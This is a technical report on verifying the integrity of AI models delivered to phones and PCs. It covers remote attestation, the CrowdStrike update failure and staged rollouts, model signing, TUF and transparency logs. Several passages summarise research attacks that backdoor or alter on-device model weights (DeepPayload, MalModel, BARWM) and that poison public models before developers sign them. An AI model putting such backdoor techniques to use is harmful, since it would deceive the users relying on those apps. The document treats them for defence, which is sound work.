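A remote check moves the decision about whether to trust an app off the phone. Google offers Android developers one called Play Integrity. The app asks Google for a signed statement on whether the app matches a version that the Play store distributed and whether the phone shows signs of tampering. The app sends the statement to the developer's server, which can refuse service if either check fails. An attacker can delete the request from a rebuilt app, but the server then receives no statement and can refuse the connection.

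This protects an attendance app, which has to send its result to an employer's server, better than a banknote reader that works offline. The statement covers the app and the phone but does not directly cover a model that the app downloaded later. The app's own check on that model is much more trustworthy if the app and phone are intact, so the two checks work best together.

### What the two reviews found

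Research on defences is mostly about theft. The summary by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, cited earlier, puts theft at about half of the defences and a quarter of the attack papers. Their 2026 review counts 71 papers in its introduction, but its selection table lists only 61, with 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. Of these, 4 attack papers and 27 defences concern theft:

4 ÷ 17 ≈ 24% of attack papers
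27 ÷ 44 ≈ 61% of defences

The imbalance is therefore larger than it appears from the summary. Only three of the 44 defences mainly address integrity, and two of those are for microcontrollers, the very small processors in sensors and appliances, so very little of this work is for phones.

The review probably also understates how much research there is on alteration. Its list of attack papers includes DeepPayload but not MalModel or BARWM, and TYPHON appeared after its cut-off at the end of 2025. Huang and colleagues include all four, but the only defence they list against altered weights is MMGuard, which is five years old.

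A likely reason is that theft costs the developer money, whereas an altered model mostly harms users. Load-time signature checks also use well-known methods, so researchers have little new to publish about them. The small number of papers therefore doesn't mean the problem is technically hard. A developer can add a signature check with standard tools, and it will work against an attacker who cannot change the app's code.

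### How realistic the attacks are

Every attack in the two reviews comes from researchers. Huang and colleagues, who have published several of them, acknowledge that many rely on strong assumptions about what an attacker can control once an app is on other people's phones, such as the pictures that reach the model. A backdoor works only if the altered model reaches the victim's phone and the trigger appears in a picture the victim takes. For the traffic-sign app, a driver would have to install the rebuilt app and then pass a sign that the attacker had marked.

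An attacker who can get a victim to install a rebuilt app could more easily add ordinary spyware. The main reason to use the model instead is to avoid detection. VirusTotal flagged none of the DeepPayload or MalModel apps, but both results are more than two years old and do not show whether Google's own app review would have caught the apps.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study of more than 200,000 Android apps in which simply unpacking the apps yielded about 49% of their models. More advanced methods, such as reading a model from memory, often failed outside the laboratory. Rebuilding apps is easier. THEMIS, which has to change a model's weights to add its ownership mark, succeeded in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play in 2025. Its purpose is benign, but the result is good evidence that most of those apps would accept an altered model.

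The samples provide little evidence about newer kinds of model. DeepPayload and BARWM targeted image models, which usually choose from a fixed list of labels. An attacker trying to make a language model give one false answer would have to account for many possible wordings of the question. But a language model can control other apps, so a successful change could do more damage.

The assumptions are weaker if the attacker reaches the model before the developer signs the app. Many developers start from public models, partly because training a new one is expensive. If someone has altered the public copy, the developer may build it into the app and sign the result. Every user then receives the altered model in a genuine app, and neither Android's signature check nor a remote check will detect the change. Li and colleagues advise developers to verify where their models come from, which is easier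 if the model's supplier has signed it.

### What an outside assessor could check

When a model is inside the app package, an assessor can download the app from the store, extract the model and calculate its hash before most users have updated. After the update, they can compare the package on a user's phone with the one they tested. Encryption makes this harder because it hides the model from assessors as well as thieves. The developer could solve this by publishing the hash of the encrypted file and giving an assessor access to the decrypted model.

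Downloaded models are harder to assess because the developer's server can send different files to different users, and Android normally prevents other apps from reading the downloaded file. An assessor who tests one phone cannot tell whether other users have the same model. The app could report the model's hash to its user, backed by a remote check of the app and phone, but the developer would have to build this in.

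The assessor can still test whether the app checks its downloads by changing one byte of the downloaded model on a rooted test phone and restarting the app. If the app rejects the file, it has some kind of load-time check; if it runs normally, it probably has none. Repeating this on a few hundred popular apps would take modest effort and cover the delivery route that DeepPayload did not test.

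## The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024: a signed data update released to everyone at once

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The computers crashed, and many could not start again. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

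The faulty file held detection rules, which describe the activity Falcon should look for. These rules are closely comparable to an AI model's weights because both are data that a program already on the device reads and acts on. CrowdStrike also updated the rules more often than the program and tested them less. A bug caused the crashes, but the damage was so widespread because CrowdStrike released the file to everyone at once.

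### The fast route and the slow route

Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on a customer's computer, received two kinds of update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a full sensor release contains the program code and the AI models that help detect attacks. CrowdStrike tests each release, runs it on its own machines and sends it to early adopters before offering it to everyone. Customers can keep some of their computers one or two versions behind.

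CrowdStrike sent the detection rules by a faster route, in files it calls channel files. These let its engineers respond to a new attack method without changing the sensor's code. An automated validator checked each new set of rules, but CrowdStrike did not stage the rollout, and customers had much less control over when the rules arrived.

CrowdStrike therefore shipped Falcon's AI models by the slower, safer route. Customers could stay on older models for a while, which Apple and Microsoft do not allow for their built-in language models. Gemini Nano and Phi Silica update separately from the operating system, much as the channel files updated separately from the sensor. A separate route makes it possible to test the models less, though it doesn't mean that Google and Microsoft do.

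### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition for the detection rules listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The mismatch did no harm at first. For each field, a rule can contain either a specific pattern to match or a wildcard, which accepts anything. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The new feature passed a stress test in March, and the four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April worked as expected.

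On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator compared them with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list of values and reached an invalid memory address. The sensor code ran in the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole system.

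The validator checked the rules against a description of the sensor instead of running them in the sensor. Developers make a similar mistake when they test only the full-precision version of a model that ships compressed.

Outside certification did not catch the fault either. CrowdStrike submits each Windows sensor release to Microsoft's hardware certification programme, which tests it with the channel files current at the time, so the tests could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote later. Likewise, an assessor who approves a phone's AI software with its current model cannot have tested the models that arrive later.

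CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of fields when it builds the sensor, another when the sensor reads a rule, and a test of every new rule before release. These should prevent a repeat of this fault, but staged rollout is more useful against faults that nobody has thought to test for.

### Why authentic delivery did not help

Plushcap's *Tech Analysis*, a brief summary of a CrowdStrike post, mentions checksums, which detect an altered file, and certificate pinning, which makes a program accept only a server it already knows. These checks would not have stopped the update, because the file came from CrowdStrike and arrived unaltered.

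A freshness check would not have helped, because the faulty file was the newest version. Strict rollback protection could have made things worse by blocking a return to the older, working file. A public list of hashes would only have confirmed that everyone had the same faulty file.

### Withdrawal in 78 minutes, repair over days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that came online after that were not affected. Those that had already crashed still had the file on their disks, and because Falcon's driver loads early in startup, Windows could crash again before the sensor could download a corrected file.

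To repair a computer, someone had to start it in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. Administrators could sometimes automate this, but otherwise someone had to visit each machine. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*, Microsoft's David Weston recalls customers telling him they had to fly to oil rigs by helicopter.

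CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These figures include any machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in use was probably lower.

Microsoft has since built quick machine recovery, which starts a computer in a separate recovery environment after repeated crashes and checks Windows Update for a fix. Weston told CRN that Microsoft could have used it to delete the channel file remotely. However, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes the feature as on by default only for Windows 11 Home. Administrators of business computers, the kind mostly hit in 2024, have to turn it on themselves.

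A faulty language model should usually be easier to replace than the faulty CrowdStrike file, because the device can still start and download another model. But if a program needs the model during startup, a model file that crashes the program could cause the same restart loop. A device can break such a loop without a network connection if it keeps the previous file and returns to it after several failed starts.

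The previous model file is less useful when the fault is a wrong answer. People may take weeks to notice that summaries have got worse, and by then AICore will have deleted the old Gemini Nano. Restoring the old model also does not correct messages already sent.

### How large the first group must be

The first group in a staged rollout must be large enough to reveal a fault. If a fault appears on a share p of devices, the chance that at least one device in a group of n shows it is:

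1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a fault on 1 device in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 will probably miss it:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

A group of 30,000 will probably show it:

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about three times as many devices as the number in which one fails.

CrowdStrike's fault was far more common than this. It occurred the next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, which happens in ordinary use. Even if only half of the computers had crashed, a group of ten would have had a 99.9% chance of at least one crash. Releasing the update to 1,000 computers first would have limited the damage to those computers instead of 8.5 million.

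Starting with 1,000 devices is safer than starting with 30,000, because a fault that breaks every updated device would break only 1,000. The supplier can expand to 30,000 once common faults are unlikely.

The calculation assumes that the fault appears while the supplier is watching. If only one in ten of the faulty devices shows a problem on the first day, the group of 30,000 has about a 26% chance of revealing the fault that day, instead of 95%. CrowdStrike now waits each time it extends an update to more customers, and collects data on how the update affects their machines.

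It also assumes that the group resembles everyone else. Phi Silica has at least six builds per release, so a first group of 30,000 might include only 5,000 PCs with each build. If the fault affects 1 in 10,000 PCs with one build, the chance of seeing it falls to about 39%. Restoring the 95% chance would take 30,000 PCs for every build, or 180,000 in total.

Someone also has to recognise the fault in the data. CrowdStrike's count of online sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week. A fault that disables 1 computer in 10,000 would be too small to notice within that variation, so the supplier needs crash reports that identify the program responsible.

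### Models that answer wrongly without crashing

A crash is easy to detect, but a wrong summary looks much like a good one. Suppose an update makes 1 summary in 100 wrong where the old model was right, and users report 1 in 100 of those errors. Only 1 summary in 10,000 then leads to a report, so the updated model must produce 30,000 summaries before the supplier has a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

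A single complaint is also weak evidence against an update, because people complained about the old model too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 6 complaints per 10,000 summaries, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the supplier needs about 860,000 summaries from each version. Total complaints may not rise even if the update causes many negative flips, because it may also correct old mistakes.

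Testing the model on a fixed set of questions with known answers gives a much better signal. As with Phi Silica, about 300 cases should reveal a failure rate of 1%. More phones with the same build add little, because the model should make mostly the same mistakes on each. The supplier can run these tests before release and again on a few devices during the rollout. Chrome's test prompts for Gemini Nano are a simple version of this.

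Test questions can still miss what people ask. While a phone holds two versions of a model, it could run both on the same request and report only whether the answers differ substantially. This would use extra battery, and a different answer is not necessarily a worse one. But unusually frequent differences in one language or on one chip would be good reason to pause the rollout. Google does not describe AICore as doing this.

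### What privacy limits do to monitoring

Privacy is a smaller obstacle to monitoring crashes, because a crash report can contain the version number and the error without any of the user's text. Total Defense, a security vendor, says it monitors no personal data when it looks for deployment problems.

Some suppliers monitor wrong answers as well as crashes. During a rollout of its security product, Defender, Microsoft tracks false positives, which are harmless files or actions that the product flags as threats. An engineer can usually examine a flagged program without reading anything private, but judging an AI summary of someone's messages requires reading the messages.

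A phone can make reports more private by adding noise. Suppose it checks each answer with a local test, then flips a virtual coin. On heads, it truthfully reports whether the answer failed, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. A single report reveals little about the user, but the supplier can still estimate the overall failure rate.

The noise makes a decline much harder to detect. If the true failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the share of "yes" reports rises only from 25.5% to 26%. With one report per phone, and the same 80% chance of detection and 5% risk of a false alarm, the supplier needs about 120,000 phones with each version. Without noise, it would need about 2,300, so a privacy rule can make the smallest useful first group about fifty times larger.

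Volunteers who agree to share full answers would reduce the number needed, although they may not use the model as other people do. Dedicated test devices are probably the best place for an outside assessor to start, since they hold no private data and the assessor can keep every answer.

### The outside reviews

After the failure, CrowdStrike hired two outside software-security firms to review the sensor's code. It also announced an independent review of its whole quality process, from development to release. Its root-cause report, published on 6 August 2024, names neither firm and gives no findings from these reviews, which had just begun.

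The report states that the memory error was independently reviewed and did not allow writing to arbitrary memory. According to Plushcap's summary, CrowdStrike and outside researchers concluded that an attacker could not use the error to run code or gain extra privileges. These findings address whether the bug was a security hole, but customers also needed to know whether another bad file could reach everyone at once.

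Only the process review could answer that question. To be useful, a published version would need to give the size of each rollout group, the waiting time between groups and the results that stop a release. It should also describe a trial in which the reviewers submit a deliberately faulty file and see how far it gets.

### Microsoft's rules for security vendors

Microsoft met security vendors and government officials in September 2024 to discuss safer updates. It then added deployment rules to version 3.0 of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for companies that make security software for Windows. Members must release updates gradually through deployment rings (successive groups of devices), monitor the results and test their incident response plans.

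Weston told CRN in mid-2025 that vendors who don't meet the requirements cannot be partners and lose access to the systems that come with membership. Dozens of vendors had complied by then, while others were still changing their code or architecture. CrowdStrike said it had met all the new standards.

Public evidence of compliance is limited. WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR*, one vendor's account of its own practices, describes four release channels, staged rollout and data collection that can prompt a pause, but it gives no group sizes or waiting times. WatchGuard's installer also restores the previous version if an upgrade fails, but that would not necessarily have helped in July 2024, when the file arrived successfully and caused the crash afterwards.

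An older version of Microsoft's membership page lists yearly certification by an independent laboratory as a requirement, but the tests it describes mostly measure protection against malware. The laboratories could also test rollouts by placing test computers with many different customers and recording when each computer receives a new file. If all the computers receive it within a few minutes, the vendor probably isn't staging the release.

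Microsoft is also reducing the damage a faulty security product can do. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced the general release of the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel. A memory error outside the kernel would normally crash the product instead of Windows.

According to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*, CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in the first quarter of 2027, alongside a preview version of Defender. CrowdStrike presents it as an addition to Falcon's kernel protections, and Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers. Weston also pointed out that a security product can disable a computer from outside the kernel, for example by deleting a system file. He considers safe deployment the most important measure, with good reason, because releasing an update to a small group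 first limits the damage wherever the faulty code runs.

### When a repair is urgent

A slow rollout leaves most devices without a repair while the supplier waits, which can do serious harm when many flaws need fixing. @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026), from a Japanese technology site, counted 1,093 flaws that Microsoft fixed in its November 2026 updates, including one in Outlook that attackers were already using. It was the third month in a row with roughly 1,000 fixes.

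Releasing updates quickly can also cause problems. Microsoft's September 2026 update stopped some USB audio devices from working, and the full fix didn't arrive until November. Anyone who postponed updates to keep a headset working also missed about two months of security fixes. HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery* describes a partial solution, Known Issue Rollback, which reverses one faulty change and leaves the rest of the update in place.

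Microsoft recommends that most customers install monthly updates to Defender, its own security product, as they arrive. It suggests that customers who want more control send the updates to less important computers first. This is sensible for one company, but if every customer waits for others to go first, nobody finds the faults. The supplier still has to recruit an early group that includes the common types of device.

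Even an urgent update should go to a small group first, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1 update in 1,000 would disable every computer that receives it. Sending each update to 8.5 million computers at once would then disable an average of 8,500 computers per update. If releasing each update to 1,000 computers an hour early would catch nearly all such faults, the delay is worthwhile unless it lets attackers break into more than about 8,500 extra computers. This treats a disabled computer and a hacked one as equally bad, which will not always be right, but few repairs are too urgent to wait an hour.

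For example, a supplier could send a repair for a model's safety filter to 1,000 phones running each build, watch for crashes for an hour and release it to everyone the same day. A new model meant only to write better summaries can wait several weeks while testers compare its answers with the old model's.

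## Model signing and public logs: proving which file was released

An outsider who copies SafetyCore's model from a phone can calculate its hash but has no official hash to compare it with. Model signing and public logs can provide one. A supplier's signature shows which files belong to a release, and a public log helps outsiders confirm that everyone received the same release.

Google has logged the system images of its Pixel phones for several years and began logging its Android apps in May 2026. As of November 2026, no public log appears to cover the models those apps download separately.

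### Signing every file of a model

A model release usually contains other files besides the weights, such as adapters, settings and a component that turns text into numbers. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool that signs all of the files together. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the tool works with models of any format and size.

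The tool first calculates a hash of every file. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, it then writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash. For a small model, the manifest might contain these entries, with the hashes shortened:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| weights.bin | 9f2c… |
| summary-adapter.bin | 41d7… |
| tokenizer.json | c803… |
| settings.json | 7ae5… |

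The supplier signs the manifest. To verify the model, a user checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with those in the manifest. This catches changes that a hash of the weights alone would miss, such as a lower threshold in a message filter's settings file.

A supplier can sign with an ordinary secret key, but the project recommends Sigstore, a free signing service. The supplier's build system proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and the certificate in a public log. The supplier has no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the build system can still obtain a certificate in its name.

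A public log records a rogue insider's signature but does not block it, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes too far in presenting the log as a way to stop an insider from releasing models in the company's name. Someone at the company has to watch the log for signatures the company did not intend. Users also have to know which identity to expect, since anyone can use Sigstore to sign a model under their own name.

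### The specification and its users

Maruseac (2025) announced a written standard for the method, the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, in June 2025. He credits contributors from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and several other companies. Google (2025) called the software's April release the first stable version, but the October package listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the software "alpha". The label may be out of date.

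HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the OMS standard, says that two large model catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, are adopting it, but does not say how many models have been signed. Both catalogues mainly serve developers, so the standard is most useful against the attack described for Android apps, in which someone alters a public model before a developer builds it into an app. Google and Microsoft do not describe using OMS to deliver Gemini Nano or Phi Silica.

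A signature no longer protects a model once the developer changes it. For example, quantization rewrites the weights file, so its hash no longer matches the signed manifest, and someone has to sign the quantized version as well.

Full verification also requires reading every file. That is acceptable after a download, but a hash tree works better for checking a large model at every load.

### The four roles of The Update Framework

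A signed manifest from last year is still valid, so an attacker could present it as the current one. The Update Framework (TUF) solves this by dividing the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

The root role signs a list of the keys that devices should trust and the number of signatures each role needs. The supplier keeps the root keys offline and uses them mainly to replace other keys. The targets role signs the list of released files, with their hashes and sizes. A supplier may have several such lists, perhaps one from the team that trains the base model and another from the team that trains adapters. The snapshot role signs the current version number of every list. The timestamp role signs a very short file that identifies the current snapshot and expires soon, often within a few days.

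| Attack | What the device finds | Role that provides the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting a file | The file's hash differs from the signed list | Targets |
| Sending an old version (rollback) | A version number is lower than one it has already accepted | Snapshot and timestamp |
| Mixing versions | One list has a different version from the one in the snapshot | Snapshot |
| Withholding new releases | The timestamp has expired, and no valid replacement arrives | Timestamp |

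Mixing versions is a realistic problem for language models because adapters depend on their base model. Suppose the supplier has just released version 7 of both, and an attacker sends a phone the new base model with the version 6 adapter. Each file matches a list that the supplier signed. But the snapshot gives version 7 for the adapter list, so the phone rejects the version 6 list.

In a rollback attack, the attacker might send a complete set of old lists that all agree with each other. A phone that has accepted a newer timestamp will reject the set because its version number is lower. A new phone may have no newer number to compare, in which case it can reject the set only if the old timestamp has expired.

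If an attacker blocks the connection entirely, the phone can detect within days that its information is out of date, but it cannot download the new model. It could warn the user and keep running the old one.

The timestamp key is the most exposed because a server uses it constantly. Someone who steals it can hide new releases for a while by renewing an old timestamp, but cannot approve a new model without the targets key. Separating the powers of these keys was a main aim of the 2010 work by Samuel and colleagues on stolen keys, from which TUF developed.

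TUF also makes it easier to undo a bad update while still blocking rollback attacks. Its version numbers apply to the signed lists, so if list 7 contains a faulty model, the supplier can sign a list 8 that contains the model from list 6. Phones accept the old model because the list is new. An attacker cannot do the same without the supplier's keys.

Apple achieves much of this by approving each update separately for each device. TUF does not require per-device approval, since every device can receive the same signed files from any server. This makes it easier for outsiders to collect and check the files.

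### Two signatures out of three

TUF lets a supplier require several signatures for one role. For example, a supplier could give keys for the targets role to its release manager, its head of security and an outside assessor, and require signatures from any two of them.

The build system produces the new model file and lists its hash. The assessor tests that exact file and signs the list, and the release manager signs the same list. The phone already has a root file naming the three permitted keys. It confirms that the list was signed with two different permitted keys, checks the model's hash against the list and installs the model.

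An attacker who steals the release manager's key can produce only one valid signature, so the phone rejects the attacker's model. If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are unrelated, the chance of losing at least two is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

In practice the thefts may be related, because a single intruder could reach both employees' computers. The outside key helps most against such an intruder, because it is on another organisation's systems.

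However, the two employees can also approve a model without the assessor. To guarantee outside approval, the supplier must require signatures from both the assessor and one employee. TUF normally counts every key in a role equally, so the supplier needs a second role that must also sign. A published extension to TUF allows this.

Requiring the assessor makes urgent repairs harder. If each keyholder is unavailable 5% of the time, the supplier can release a model at these times:

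any two of three: 1 − (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) ≈ 99.3%

assessor plus either employee: 0.95 × (1 − 0.05²) ≈ 94.8%

The stricter rule would block releases for about 19 days a year, and the looser one for fewer than three. Appointing a second assessor, so that either could sign, would cut the 19 days to about two. That seems acceptable in return for outside approval, especially if both assessors agree in advance on a short test for urgent repairs.

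The assessor's signature is only as informative as the test behind it, and an assessor who sees only the hashes cannot confirm anything about how the models behave. For Phi Silica, an assessor would have to receive and test at least six builds per release, then confirm that the signed list contains the hashes of the tested files.

Sigstore protects its own root in a similar way, requiring signatures from three of five keyholders, who come from different organisations. Google separates duties internally. Its engineer Billy Lau told Help Net Security that no single person has the access to publish a program without triggering verification (*Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*). This separation should make an insider attack harder, but it gives outsiders no say over a release.

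### How a public log proves what it contains

Even with several keyholders, a supplier could secretly sign a special model for one person. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. The supplier adds an entry for every release, and anyone can read the log. A hash tree over the entries lets outsiders check that a release is in the log and that earlier entries haven't been changed or removed, without downloading the whole log.

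An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular release. Take a log with four releases, A, B, C and D. The log hashes each release, then combines the hashes in pairs:

root of 4 = hash(AB, CD)

To check release C, a user obtains the hash of D and the combined hash AB, then recalculates the root. If the result matches the published root, C is in the log. The proof stays small as the log grows. Google archived its first log of Android apps at 1,797,152 entries, which is between 2²⁰ and 2²¹. A proof for that log needs at most 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes.

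A consistency proof shows that the supplier has only added entries. Suppose the log grows to eight releases:

root of 8 = hash(root of 4, EFGH)

A user who kept the old root obtains the combined hash EFGH and uses the two to recalculate the new root. If the supplier has since deleted or changed release B, the check fails because the result does not match the log's new root.

Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) advised users to check the log's consistency before trusting its contents. The *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* now calls this check optional because third parties do it continually.

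### Witnesses and conflicting logs

Both proofs can succeed even if the supplier shows different logs to different people. It could show one victim a log with an extra malicious entry and show everyone else the public log. Each log would be consistent with itself, and the victim's model would pass the inclusion check. The victim would discover the deception only by comparing root hashes with someone else.

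Independent organisations called witnesses make this comparison routinely. Each witness follows the log and records the last root it saw. When the supplier publishes a new root, the witness checks that it is consistent with the previous one and, if it is, adds its signature. A phone can then refuse any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

The number required matters. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, any two groups of three share at least one member:

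3 + 3 − 5 = 1

The supplier therefore cannot get two conflicting logs approved unless at least one witness signs both. If the phone required only two signatures, the supplier could get both logs approved by showing each to a different pair of witnesses, even if all four were honest.

Google's newer logs do not yet appear to have independent witnesses. Its verification page for Android apps tells users to rely on witnesses, but in November 2026 the page still listed joining a public witness network as a plan. *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post by davek from inside the Google project, nevertheless calls the log "independently witnessed". Outside parties may already be following the log informally, but this doesn't help a user whose software never compares the root it receives with the one they see.

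One of Google's logs contains a test entry, number 39, that was added by mistake. Google argues that because it cannot delete this entry, nobody can hide a malicious one. This is weak evidence because the entry shows only that Google has not altered the public log, and Google could still show someone a different log.

### Checking a Pixel phone

Google keeps a public log of factory images for the Pixel 6 and later phones, according to its *Pixel Binary Transparency*. PrivacySavvy's *Google Launches Public Ledger to Verify Android Apps* dates the log's start to October 2021. Help Net Security gives 2023, but the certificate for the log's signing key dates from July 2021, so the earlier date is probably right.

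Each entry contains a build fingerprint, which is a line of text identifying the phone model and system version, and a VBMeta digest, which is a single hash representing the operating-system images. Changing an AI model inside a verified system partition would therefore change the digest.

To check a phone, the owner connects it to a computer and reads both values. Google's open-source tool combines them into a log entry, downloads the neighbouring hashes and recalculates the root. It prints "OK" if the result matches the published root and "FAILURE" if it doesn't. An assessor can also calculate the digest from a factory image before installing it, to confirm which release they are testing.

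The phone reports its own digest in this check, so a compromised phone could report a false one, just as a compromised iPhone could report false hashes. An assessor checking someone else's phone should therefore ask for Android's hardware-signed attestation, which can include the digest.

The check also takes some technical skill, since the owner has to install developer tools and build the verifier from source code. Few owners are likely to do this after every monthly update.

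### Which models the 2026 logs cover

In May 2026 Google extended logging from Pixel system images to its own Android apps and to Mainline modules, the parts of Android that it updates through the Play store. According to Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, every production app Google releases after 1 May has a log entry. If a newer Google-signed app has no entry, Google did not intend to release it.

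An entry in the app log contains the hash of the package file, the type of hash, the package name and the version number. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* describes the same format for system modules. An app can consist of several packages, each with its own entry. In Google's example, Play services has 11 packages on one phone, and a user would have to check all of them.

These logs therefore cover a model only if it is inside a package or system image.

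| Where the model is | Coverage as of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| In a verified partition of a Pixel system image | Covered by the image's digest |
| Inside a Google app's package released after 1 May 2026 | Covered by the package's hash |
| Gemini Nano weights that AICore downloads | No log entry described |
| SafetyCore's downloaded model | No log entry described |
| Chrome's 4 GB weights file on a computer | No log entry described |
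| Inside another developer's Android app | Not covered by Google's app log |

AICore is a Google app, so its recent versions should be in the log. But Google can replace the downloaded weights without changing the app's package, and the log entry would stay the same. An assessor could confirm that a phone has the official AICore and still not know whether it has the official Gemini Nano.

Private Compute Services, the companion program that handles the downloads, may partly protect against targeted models. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) describes one of its channels as limiting downloads to "pre-specified global ML models". If the program enforces this, a server could not easily send a special model to one person. But the paper is by Google staff, predates Gemini Nano, and names no public record of the permitted models. Since the program's source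 code is public, a reviewer could check how it now recognises permitted models.

Sigstore's log records signatures on models, including those that suppliers sign with the OpenSSF tool. It comes closest to a public model log, but it covers only suppliers that choose to use it. Apple keeps a log for its Private Cloud Compute servers, and users' devices send data only to servers whose software appears in it. That log covers the server software, not the models on the devices.

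Google told Help Net Security that it is working to extend its logs to other developers. Google would probably find it easier to add its own downloaded models first. Phi Silica had 62 packages in under 16 months, and even several models with that many builds would add little to a log with more than a million entries. Each entry should list the chip and the base model version, as well as the hashes proposed earlier for Chrome's records.

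### What a valid signature leaves open

A model trained on poor data would pass every check described so far if its supplier signed it correctly and logged it promptly. Sharif similarly notes, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that Sigstore signs model files but doesn't cover the origin of the training data or the answers a model produces. The task force sets internet standards, but this draft is one person's proposal and not a standard.

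Sharif proposes signing each stage from the training data to the individual answer. A signed answer could help with complaints because it would identify which model version produced it, but the signature would not make the answer correct. Records of the training data would show where the data came from, but not whether the model had learned a backdoor from it, so an assessor would still need to test the model.

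An attacker who steals a signing key can give an altered file a valid signature. A public log helps users detect that file if the log is separate from the signing system. Google keeps the two apart, so an attacker who steals only the signing key cannot add a log entry, and a user who checks the log would find that the altered app is missing.

An attacker inside the build system can get around signing and public logs, because the supplier itself signs and logs the malicious file. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into a product while the software company SolarWinds was building it, and SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it to customers as a normal update. A public log would have listed that update as official, but it would have helped investigators establish afterwards exactly which versions were affected.

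If an attacker adds an unauthorised entry, outsiders will struggle to recognise it because, like every other entry, it is a hash with a name and a version number. The supplier is best placed to notice it, by automatically comparing each new entry with its internal list of planned releases. An outside assessor could ask for evidence that this comparison runs and that somebody responds to mismatches.

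If an ordinary program's source code is public, outsiders can also check that the released file was built from that code. The messaging app Signal, for example, lets Android users rebuild the app and confirm that the result matches the official release, as davek notes. Rebuilding a language model this way is unrealistic because it would mean repeating the training with the same data and exactly the same calculations. Repeating the compression is much more practical. A supplier could give an assessor the full-precision model and the compression settings, and the assessor could confirm that they produce the file in the log.

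### Who checks the log

davek argues that full binary transparency makes covert distribution "infeasible". This is too strong for Google's current logs, because a phone does not appear to need a log entry before it installs an update. Someone has to make the comparison.

Suppose 1 user in 100,000 checks each update. If a supplier secretly sends an altered model to a million people, at least one of them will almost certainly check:

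1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ > 99.99%

If it sends the model to only 100 people, the chance is tiny:

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%

People who expect to be targets, such as journalists, may check the log more often. The supplier also cannot be sure who will check, and an unlogged file with a valid signature would be embarrassing evidence. This should deter some attacks, but an attacker targeting a handful of people faces much less risk than one targeting millions.

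A package can also be missing from the log for harmless reasons. Google offers a script that checks every package on a phone and marks each as true or false. The log doesn't include other companies' apps or apps that Google last updated before May 2026, so a healthy phone could produce a long list of packages marked false, which users would soon learn to ignore.

Automatic checking would solve most of this. The supplier would send each update with its inclusion proof and a root signed by the witnesses, and the phone would refuse to install the update without them. This would add a few kilobytes at most, and the phone would not have to contact the log. The phone should also repeat the check whenever it switches between stored versions of a model, because a program might have altered the older file in the meantime.

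A supplier could still log a model intended for one person, for example under a court order. Automatic checks would pass, and the entry would be public but easy to overlook. A version that no test phone received might look suspicious, but so would many harmless ones, because suppliers already make separate builds for many chips and start rollouts with small groups. An assessor would need the file itself to find out what was different. Google publishes complete factory images for Pixel phones. If suppliers did the same for downloaded models, or gave approved assessors access to them, someone could run the unusual build and compare its answers with those of the ordinary one.

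## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: outside inspection of every release

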